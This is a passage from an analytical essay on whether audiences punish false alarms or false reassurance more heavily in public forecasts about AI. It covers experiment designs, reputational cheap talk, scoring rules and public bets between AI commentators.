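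Collins and Mandel also worried that asking about credibility early would change later answers. The evidence is mixed. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) cites work by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston in which repeated questions gave much the same results with more precision. But Liu and Zhang's *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (2026) cites larger experiments in which repeated questions made effects look smaller. Giving a random quarter of readers only the final questions would show whether the earlier ones change the answers.

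Dawson and colleagues allowed for losing 15% of participants to inattention and other problems. With the same allowance, researchers running the basic study would have to recruit about 1,880 people to end up with 1,600. At the $1.88 that Dawson and colleagues paid each participant, that comes to about $3,500 before fees, so cost can't be why nobody seems to have run the study.

Correcting for the effect of the news takes many more readers, because the correction doubles a difference that is itself noisy. The design that needs the fewest has about 800 readers in each of the four forecast groups and 1,600 in each of the two news-only groups, or 6,400 in all. A smaller study could use an ability whose arrival is neither good nor bad news, such as earning the exam grades that Caplan and Barnett bet on, but then Reyes's forecast would hardly be a warning.

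Whether 0.2 is small enough depends on how large the penalties are. In the experiments by Dawson and colleagues, a source's own error lowered trust in it by 0.13 to 0.83 standard deviations. If a false reassurance lowers trust in Reyes by 0.6 and a false alarm lowers it by 0.4, the study will probably detect the difference. If one error lowers trust in her by only 0.13, as it did for the CDC, and the other doesn't lower it at all, the study would usually miss the difference.

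The same arithmetic helps in judging other people's studies. Collins and Mandel planned their second experiment with 75 people per group, which was plenty for their question. A study of D with groups that size could reliably detect only differences of about 0.65 standard deviations or more, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be very weak evidence that the penalties are similar. With 784 people per group, or 400 per group and a correlation of 0.7, the margin of error is ±0.14 standard deviations. An estimate near zero would then be decent evidence that the penalties are similar, provided that at least one of the errors lowered trust. If neither did, the stories were probably too weak.

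### Readers who already have a side

Random assignment gives each group a similar mix of people who fear AI and people who don't, but it doesn't make that mix typical or keep opposite results from canceling out. If D is 0.4 among fearful readers and −0.4 among an equal number of unworried readers, the average is zero, and readers appear to penalize both errors equally when neither kind does.

The remedy is to measure readers' views of AI and report D separately for each side. With 1,600 readers split evenly, the study could detect a difference of 0.4 between the two halves. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would take 6,400 readers.

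Asking those questions about AI just before the story may put readers on guard, while asking them afterwards lets the story change the answers. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (2023) considers a compromise in which researchers randomly assign participants to answer before or after, so that they can compare the two.

Readers may also guess at Reyes's politics, and the main finding of *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise* suggests that this guess could sway them more than her 15 years of study. Leaving politics out of her biography doesn't fully solve this, because people infer a forecaster's politics from the forecast. Asking readers at the end which party she probably supports would show whether they assumed the warner and the reassurer had different politics.

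### Running out of scale

A seven-point scale can make equal penalties look unequal because ratings can't go above 7. Five studies in Boyer and Parren's *Threat-related information suggests competence* suggest that people think a source knows more when it mentions danger, so the warner may get higher ratings from the start. That advantage alone doesn't bias the comparison, because it raises her ratings after both a hit and a false alarm and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. But if readers would have given her 7.5 after a hit and the scale stops them at 7, her measured loss is half a point too small and D is half a point too large.

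This problem shows up as many answers at the top of the scale in one group. Answers clustered at the bottom can cause the same problem. According to ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*, Americans view AI scientists with more suspicion than scientists in general, so calling Reyes an AI scientist might lower her first ratings and leave them less room to fall. Researchers should use a pilot to adjust her biography until most first ratings are near the middle.

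Showing each reader several stories, as Eiser and White did with their eight events, saves money, but the first story can affect reactions to the second. Liu and Zhang calculate the resulting bias when each person sees two conditions in random order. If the lingering effect of one condition exceeds that of the other by 0.2, the combined estimate is off by 0.1, half the effect this study is designed to detect. They also show that the usual statistical check for this problem generally has less power than the test for the main effect, so passing it does little to rule the problem out. Responses to the first story each person reads still form a valid experiment, and researchers who use several stories should report that result separately.

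### Following real commentators

An experiment of this kind measures what strangers think of an invented columnist a few minutes after reading about her. To measure the effects on real columnists, such as whether producers stop booking them, a field study could track bookings, citations or subscribers for a year before and a year after a dated forecast fails.

Changes in public interest in AI affect how often all commentators are cited, so each commentator who was wrong should be compared with someone who has a similar audience and subject but had no forecast fail in that period. Suppose citations of people who gave false reassurances fall by 10% while citations of their comparisons rise by 20%. They end up with 0.9/1.2 = 75% of the citations they would otherwise have had, a penalty of 25%. If citations of people who raised false alarms rise by 8% while citations of their comparisons also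 rise by 20%, their penalty is 10%, so the penalty for false reassurance is 2.5 times as large.

Researchers have to choose the commentators before anyone knows who was right. If they start from famous failures, such as Hinton's prediction about radiologists or Ehrlich's about famine, they select people whose careers survived, and the penalty will look too small. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* comes from a panel that records forecasts years before their deadlines, and researchers could compile a list of public forecasts in the same way. If almost everyone in a finished study is still well known, the researchers probably chose them after the outcomes were known.

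The scoring also has to be even-handed. Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard* marks an expired prediction of AGI as wrong, but is more lenient with forecasters who ruled out something that later happened: "we do not penalize them for cautious underestimates" unless the prediction was clearly wrong in direction. A field study using that rule would drop the mild false reassurances and keep the glaring ones, while counting false alarms of every size. It would then find that audiences penalize false reassurance more heavily per error, even if they treated equally bad errors alike. Having two people score each claim without knowing who made it would expose some of this bias, but only if their rule treats both errors the same way.

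An error can also lower trust in the commentators used for comparison. Across their experiments, Dawson and colleagues estimate that a health agency's error lowered trust in the agency by 0.48 standard deviations and trust in an uninvolved sports blog by 0.30. Using the blog as the comparison would therefore have given a penalty of only 0.18. Participants rated both within minutes of the story, so the effect on uninvolved commentators may be weaker in real life, but a field study should still report how trust in them changed, along with the gap.

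Many skeptics' forecasts failed together when AI's mathematical results arrived in the autumn of 2026, so 20 such failures are closer to one observation than to 20. Anything else that hurt skeptics that season would look like a penalty. The researchers can test for this by rerunning the analysis as if the failures had happened six months earlier. If a penalty appears on the false date, the two groups were already diverging.

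There may be too few commentators for a field study. With 30 people who gave false reassurances, 30 who raised false alarms and 30 comparisons for each, the formula used for the experiment gives a smallest detectable difference of about one standard deviation. A field study could therefore detect a very large difference between the two penalties, but it would probably miss one of the size the experiment is designed to find.

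## What unequal penalties reward each camp for saying

A hypothetical columnist, Dana Reyes, has to decide what to write about AI before anyone knows what it will do. If she expects a false alarm to damage her credibility more than false reassurance would, or the reverse, she has a reason to risk the less damaging error, whatever she privately believes.

### The warning threshold

Suppose Reyes can say either "danger" or "safe". A hit earns her h units of credibility and an all clear earns a, while a false alarm costs her f and a miss costs m. If she thinks the event has probability p, she can expect ph − (1 − p)f from warning and (1 − p)a − pm from reassuring. Warning is better when

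ph − (1 − p)f > (1 − p)a − pm

which rearranges to

p > (a + f) / (a + f + h + m).

The right-hand side is the warning threshold, the probability above which warning is better for her reputation. The table sets h and a to 1.

| False alarm costs (f) | Miss costs (m) | Warning threshold | Effect on an honest commentator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 | Can say whichever outcome she thinks more likely |
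| 0.5 | 3 | 0.27 | Gains by warning of some events that she thinks probably won't happen |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.67 | Gains by ruling out some events that she thinks probably will happen |

If Reyes thinks a serious AI accident has a 40% chance of happening, she protects her reputation by saying "danger" to readers who mainly punish misses and "safe" to everyone else. Readers who punish misses six times as heavily as false alarms will therefore get more false alarms. If she warns them of events that she correctly gives a 30% chance, seven in ten of those warnings will be false.

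Equal penalties don't guarantee a neutral threshold for warning, because rewards also affect it. Warnings that come true get news coverage that quiet years don't. If a correct warning earns 2 points, a correct all clear earns nothing and either error loses 2, the threshold is 2/6, or 0.33.

The experiment with Reyes would give the threshold directly. The sum a + f is the gap between her ratings after an all clear and after a false alarm, and h + m is the gap between her ratings after a hit and after a false reassurance. In the example where readers really did penalize a false reassurance twice as heavily as a false alarm, those gaps were 0.5 and 1.0, so the threshold is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. In the example where the penalties were equal but news of the attack lowered everyone's ratings, both gaps were 0.5, so the threshold is 0.50. The estimate D was 0.5 in both examples and couldn't distinguish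 them without extra groups of readers. The threshold distinguishes them without those groups because bad news lowers the ratings after a hit and after a false reassurance by the same amount, leaving the gap between them unchanged.

The averages in Eiser and White's nuclear-plant experiment imply that trust was about 1.1 points higher after false alarms than after all clears, and about 1.5 points higher after hits than after misses. A plant manager who cared only about trust would therefore warn the neighbors however small the danger.

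### When audiences overlook one kind of error

Forecasters are penalized only for errors their audience notices, so each penalty has to be multiplied by the chance that the audience notices the error. Suppose a correct forecast earns 1 point, a false alarm loses 2 and a miss loses 3. If the audience notices every error, the threshold for warning is a probability of 3/7, or 0.43, which slightly favors warning. If the audience overlooks one miss in three, the expected penalty for a miss falls to 2, the same as for a false alarm. If it notices only a quarter of misses, that penalty falls to 0.75 and the threshold rises to 3/4.75, or 0.63. Reyes would then do better to rule out an event that she thinks has a 60% chance, even though her readers believe they are harder on false reassurance.

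The reverse happens if the audience notices every miss but only a quarter of false alarms, as people who live with tornado warnings might. The expected penalty for a false alarm then falls to 0.5, and the threshold to 0.27.

For AI, which camp the penalties favor probably depends on the claim. False reassurance about what AI can do mostly harms people who can't trace the harm to anyone, which should raise the threshold for warning and favor skeptics. If someone calls a particular system safe and it kills people, almost everyone will notice, so the threshold for warning about safety should be much lower.

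### Silence and claims that cannot fail

Reyes can also say nothing, which brings no reward or penalty. Warning is better than silence only if p is above f/(h + f), and reassurance is better only if p is below a/(a + m). If the penalty for either error is 2, she should warn above 67%, reassure below 33% and otherwise keep quiet. Heavy penalties therefore remove uncertain people from the debate and leave the confident ones. If each penalty were 1, silence would never be her best choice.

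A warning without a date is a better bet than silence, because it can earn credit but can never become a false alarm. Readers who want dates therefore have to give more credit to dated warnings that come true. If Reyes thinks an event has a 60% chance of happening by her deadline, and a false alarm loses her 2 units of credit, a correct dated warning has to earn at least 1.33 units more than a correct undated one before the date is worth including.

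Skeptics gain little by leaving the date out of a prediction, but much more by not saying what would prove it wrong. For example, no exam result could disprove "AI will never truly understand a novel," because the claim doesn't say what counts as truly understanding.

Both camps can drift toward such claims without anyone intending to mislead. A commentator makes a dated prediction, loses credibility when it fails, and makes a vaguer one next time. Audiences also tend to prefer confident forecasters, and a forecaster can sound confident about a vague claim with little risk of being proved wrong. A risk warner can end up saying that AI will certainly ruin us unless governments act, and a skeptic that machines will certainly never think. Neither statement has a date or a test, so f and m are close to zero for both.

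Loyal followers strengthen the incentive to favor one side. Suppose Reyes's readers fear AI and give her an extra 1.5 units whenever she warns, whatever happens afterwards. With a penalty of 2 for either error, her threshold for warning falls from 0.50 to (3 − 1.5)/6, or 0.25. A columnist whose readers give the same bonus for reassurance has a threshold of 0.75. If both columnists think an event has a 50% chance, Reyes will predict it and the other will rule it out. Once the bonus reaches 3 units, the evidence no longer affects what either of them should say.

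Commentators can also choose their readers. Suppose Reyes can write for people who barely mind false alarms (f = 0.5, m = 3) or for people who barely mind misses (f = 2, m = 0.5). She does best by warning the first group if she thinks the event more likely than not, and by reassuring the second group otherwise. This has the good effect that she says what she thinks is more likely, but she loses only 0.5 units if she is wrong. Even if she has no idea and puts the chance at 50%, she can expect to gain 0.25 units by sounding sure. With a single audience that penalized either error by 2 units, she would expect to lose 0.5 units by doing so and would keep quiet.

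### Why experts hide what they know

So far the audience has applied fixed penalties. A more thoughtful audience would use each forecast and its outcome to judge how well informed the expert is. Economists call this reputational cheap talk, because the expert's words affect her only through her reputation. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, proved that under very general conditions such an expert can't be fully truthful, even if she has no stake in what listeners decide.

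In the simplest case, an event will or won't happen, and an expert has private evidence that is right with some average probability, say 70%. Suppose everyone starts by giving an AI disaster a 10% chance, and then the expert finds alarming evidence. By Bayes' rule, the chance of disaster rises only to 0.07/(0.07 + 0.27), or 21%. "Safe" is still much more likely to prove right, so she says "safe" and keeps the evidence to herself. She will report evidence of this quality honestly only if people initially put the chance between 30% and 70%.

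In this example, both errors already damage the speaker's reputation equally, so equalizing the penalties wouldn't make her honest. She would still have an incentive to say what people already expect. That incentive discourages warnings about risk where most people think AI is harmless, and skepticism where everyone expects superintelligence soon.

An expert in this position also can't convey how strong her evidence is. Ottaviani and Sørensen found in *Professional Advice* (1999) that, in the setting they studied, she can get at most two different messages across, so listeners learn little more than which way her evidence points. This could be one reason public arguments about AI so often come down to "danger" against "safe", although the theory wasn't written about AI and loud disagreement has other causes.

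Forecasts of dates have a similar problem. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, start from an honest forecast, a weighted average of what everyone expects and what the forecaster's own evidence indicates. Suppose most people expect AGI in 2045, a forecaster's own evidence points to 2029, and both deserve equal weight. Her honest forecast is 2037. But if the audience takes forecasts at face value, she looks best informed by pretending that her evidence pointed to 2037, so she announces 2041, the average of 2037 and 2045. An audience that expects this will allow for it, and will get forecasts that are unbiased but less precise than they could have been.

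Competition for a single prize has the opposite effect. If only the best forecaster wins, anyone who agrees with the crowd has to share the prize, so forecasters exaggerate how their views differ. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies of professional forecasters whose errors fit this pattern. A commentator trying to keep a steady job might therefore move a forecast toward the consensus, while one competing for a single television slot might pick an extreme date.

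Vong (2025), in *Reputational cheap talk versus prior information*, finds that a listener should ignore such an expert altogether when the listener's own information is neither very poor nor very good, however much the expert knows.

### Urns and colored shells

Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the theory in a laboratory with balls that had a colored shell and a hidden colored core. In the main experiment, 94 people played as reporters or evaluators. A reporter saw the color of the shell and told an evaluator "blue" or "orange". The evaluator then saw the core and estimated the chance that the ball came from an informative urn, where shell and core always matched, rather than an uninformative one, where their colors were unrelated. The higher this estimate, the more the reporter earned. Most cores were blue, and reporters could lie only by calling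 an orange shell blue.

When six cores in ten were blue, a core in an orange shell was probably orange (67%). Honesty paid slightly better than lying, given how evaluators behaved, but reporters planned to be truthful only 49% of the time. When eight in ten were blue, even a core in an orange shell was probably blue (57%). Lying then paid much better, and reporters planned to be truthful 37% of the time.

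About 41% of reporters mostly lied in both conditions and 30% mostly told the truth in both, even when it cost them money. Another 15% mostly told the truth when six cores were blue and mostly lied when eight were. The theory allows for that pattern and for lying in both conditions, but not for telling the truth when eight cores were blue.

Evaluators knew that the informative urn had a 50% chance before they heard anything. Their average estimates afterwards show how each kind of claim affected a reporter's reputation.

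| Report | Six cores in ten are blue | Eight cores in ten are blue |
|---|---|---|
| "Blue", and right | 54% | 56% |
| "Blue", and wrong | 35% | 30% |
| "Orange", and right | 59% | 59% |
| "Orange", and wrong | 15% | 17% |

Reporters were penalized about twice as heavily for wrongly predicting the less common color as for wrongly predicting the more common one. This was partly due to the rules. Nobody could falsely report "orange", so an "orange" report that turned out wrong proved that the urn was uninformative, and the correct estimate was zero. But the same reasoning applies outside the laboratory. A commentator who repeats the conventional view and is wrong might only have been going along with everyone else, whereas one who defies it and is wrong must have trusted bad evidence. If audiences of AI commentary reason this way, they penalize whoever contradicts the prevailing view more heavily,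 which could be either those who warn of risks or the skeptics as that view changes over time.

Evaluators were also harsher than the evidence justified. When eight cores in ten were blue, they lowered their estimate to 30% after a wrong "blue" report, but the correct estimate, given how often reporters actually lied, was 44%. This harshness made lying less attractive, but not enough to make honesty the better strategy.

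In another version, a computer replaced the evaluators and took every report at face value. This made reporters truthful 17 percentage points more often when six in ten cores were blue, but made no difference when eight in ten were. In Bocconi University's *Why pundits can be unreliable*, Nunnari recommends judging experts on their accuracy after the event, not on the advice itself. That should help most when the outcome is in doubt. Most people probably think an AI catastrophe next year is very unlikely, and in such cases experts' concern for their reputation does the least to get them to share private evidence of danger.

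### Giving people a probability or telling them what to do

A commentator could state a probability instead of choosing between "danger" and "safe", if audiences can use one. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, tested whether 240 students could. In each of 100 rounds, a student could pay a fixed cost (25 tokens for half the students, 75 for the rest) or risk losing 100 tokens. The chance of a loss averaged 50% but changed every round. Some students saw the current probability, some saw flat advice to pay or take the risk, some saw both, and some neither.

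To keep the most tokens on average, a student should buy protection whenever the probability of a loss exceeds the cost of protection divided by the size of the loss. That threshold is 25% for the cheap protection and 75% for the expensive kind. Without a forecast, the student does best by always buying the cheap protection and never buying the expensive kind. A forecast is useful when it gives the student a reason to do otherwise.

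| Best action | Students who saw only a probability | Students who saw only advice | Students who saw both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the habit and pay 75 | 88% did so | 62% | 82% |
| Break the habit and take the risk | 94% | 68% | 91% |
| Keep the habit of taking the risk | 81% | 86% | 83% |
| Keep the habit of paying 25 | 78% | 87% | 83% |

Flat advice was slightly better at getting students to carry on as usual, but probabilities were much better at getting them to change. The reason seems to be a cry-wolf effect. The more often forecasts had been wrong, the less willing students were to change their habit in response to the next one, and flat advice lost more influence than probabilities did. Explaining to another group how the advice was calculated weakened the effect slightly but didn't significantly improve their choices.

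Students with cheap protection normally bought it, and earlier forecasting errors made them less responsive to reassurances that they didn't need it. So errors can weaken reassurances as well as warnings if the audience is already being careful. The effect was somewhat stronger for students with expensive protection, who had to believe a warning before they would buy. Most people now live as though AI won't change much soon, so unqualified warnings risk losing more influence than unqualified reassurances do. For a skeptic trying to calm a worried safety conference, reassurances would carry the greater risk.

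In the game, a flat "safe" or "dangerous" also hides the probability behind it. Someone who can easily take protection should do so once the probability of danger passes 25%. If Reyes's own threshold is 67%, she will say "safe" about a danger that she puts at 50%, and that reader will wrongly go unprotected. Reyes could instead state the 50% and let readers compare it with their own thresholds.

### Dates, probabilities and scoring rules

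Giving a forecast a date and a probability makes both false alarms and false reassurance easier to notice. It should also reduce the penalty for each, since a forecaster who said 30% was never certain. But lay readers often judge a forecast only by whether the event it named happened. Readers who use a scoring rule avoid this problem.

Suppose Reyes believes an event has a 30% chance of happening. If she says so, her Brier score (lower is better) will be 0.49 if it happens and 0.09 if it doesn't, so her expected score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If she says 10% to sound reassuring, her expected score worsens to 0.25. If she says 60% to sound alarmed, it worsens to 0.30. Statisticians call the Brier score proper because a forecaster can expect her best score by stating her true belief. It also penalizes false alarms and false reassurance equally. Saying 90% about something that doesn't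 happen scores 0.81, the same as saying 10% about something that does.

Ranking forecasters by their scores can undo this. Suppose ten people all believe 30% and a prize goes to whoever has the best score on that one question. If everyone is honest, they tie and each has a one-in-ten chance of the prize. If Reyes alone says 0%, she has a 70% chance of winning outright, because she wins whenever the event doesn't happen, even though her expected score worsens from 0.21 to 0.30. According to CXO Advisory's summary of a 2007 paper by Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler, forecasters who want to beat one another state extreme probabilities. Publishing each person's score over many questions is better than naming a winner.

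### Public bets

A bet forces two people to agree on a date and a test, and makes the result hard for the loser to ignore. It also exposes false alarms and false reassurance equally, because one side has to lose. In June, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) challenged Musk over his optimism about AGI. Miles Brundage, the policy researcher who warned of a very serious AI incident in 2025, later accepted a different bet from Marcus.

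*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out a bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage on ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, writing 10,000 lines of code without a bug and making a Nobel-caliber discovery. Brundage wins if a panel of judges accepted by both men decides that AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027. Marcus stakes $2,000 against Brundage's $20,000, so Brundage comes out ahead on average only if his chance of winning is above 20,000/22,000, or 91%. Marcus comes out ahead on average if Brundage's chance is below that, so he could have taken the bet while expecting to lose it. The announcement warns readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. On Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

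Both men have promised to donate their money whoever wins, and the result decides only who picks the charity, so being wrong carries almost no financial penalty. But the bet makes people more likely to notice the error, which may matter more to commentators whose livelihoods depend on their reputations.

A bet has already shown one AI skeptic to be wrong. In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt bet $750 against the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu's $250 that by 2030 AI would not be able to write, on its own, number theory papers worthy of a top journal in the field. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, he conceded in August 2026, more than three years early. No AI had yet written such a paper, but he expected one very soon. He said he had assumed that a model able to produce one paper of that quality could produce any of them, but the models had instead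 made up for missing human skills with superhuman ones. Without the bet, his view that AI would do high-quality research "probably in the next couple of decades" would have been much harder to mark wrong.

Betting odds only put a limit on the probability each side believes, so it helps to publish the probabilities too. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, by Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus), does this. Remmelt gives himself about a 25% chance of winning, and his opponent gives him about 4%. If there is no crash, Remmelt loses the bet but gets a respectable Brier score of about 0.06. A reader who saw only the result would think his forecast was worse than it was.

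Bets work badly over long periods because few people care much about a payment ten years away. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* suggests a series of two-year contracts instead. Bets on extinction are harder still, because a risk warner who wins can't collect. The skeptic can instead pay at the start and get the money back with interest if everyone is still alive at the deadline. But if the risk warner is right, no audience will be left to adjust anyone's reputation.

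### Panels and public ledgers

Bets record only the beliefs of people who like betting. A standing panel such as LEAP, on which Todd forecasts, asks experts, superforecasters and the public the same dated questions. This records errors, including many misses, by people who would never have announced a prediction. Most panelists expected that by the end of 2026 AI would have an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a person three hours, but it reached that level in April. Todd had predicted six hours, which seems on track.

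Panels also let forecasters learn from their errors. Todd says he had corrected two mistakes by the end of 2025, including a misjudgment of how benchmark scores rise, and that his forecasts were better afterwards. But he calls his panel forecasts "rushed". Panelists have little reason to think hard about their beliefs if nobody reads about their errors, though they also have little reason to hide them.

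Records of AI predictions have to include both claims that something will happen and claims that it won't. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by mid-August, of which one came true and four failed. All five said that AI would do something, such as replace radiologists or write 90% of code, so the verdicts could only expose people who expected too much of AI. An audience that learned about errors only from such a list would never notice a failed prediction that something wouldn't happen. If both errors carried a penalty of 2 when noticed, the threshold would rise to 0.75, and commentators would do best to rule out anything less likely than that.

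The remedy is to pair each claim with its opposite. When the ledger's editors add someone who predicted that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, they could also look for someone who predicted it wouldn't, and grade both by the same rule on the same day. If only one side made a dated claim, the editors should say so, because otherwise a camp that avoids dates would seem to make no mistakes.

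### Whether false reassurance ought to cost more

False reassurance about an AI disaster is often more harmful than a false alarm, because it could lead to deaths, while a false alarm wastes some money. Many people will argue that audiences should therefore punish false reassurance more. The difference in harm matters when deciding how to act on a forecast, but it doesn't follow that the forecast should be graded differently.

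Suppose protection against an AI attack costs a city $8 million and an unprotected attack would cost it $40 million. The city should buy protection if the chance of an attack is above 8/40, or 20%. That threshold already accounts for the greater harm from a miss, which is why the city can be right to buy protection even when an attack probably won't happen.

Suppose the city also grades its forecaster with a Brier score that counts triple when an attack happens. A forecaster who believes p gets the best expected score by reporting 3p/(1 + 2p), so if she believes 10% she will report 25%. Because that is above the city's 20% threshold, the city spends $8 million to avoid an expected loss of $4 million. It has counted the harm twice, once in the grade and once in the decision. A city that understood the rule could convert 25% back to 10%, but most readers would assume 25% was her actual estimate.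 The inflated number would mislead readers with different costs in different ways.

A better way to reflect the stakes is to give important questions more weight whatever the outcome. If the score on the attack question counts triple whether or not the attack happens, a forecaster who believes the chance is 10% still does best by saying 10%, and she has three times as much reason to get it right.

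The objection is stronger when the source has to act as well as forecast. Someone in charge of a dam siren has to either sound it or stay silent, even when the danger is uncertain, and a town can reasonably want them to err toward sounding it. Similarly, when an AI company decides whether to release a model, people should judge it by the harm its decision risks as well as by its forecasts. A company that hides evidence of danger also deserves blame for the dishonesty itself, even if the danger never arrives. But most skeptics and risk warners only tell other people how likely something is, and those people can weigh the harm for themselves.
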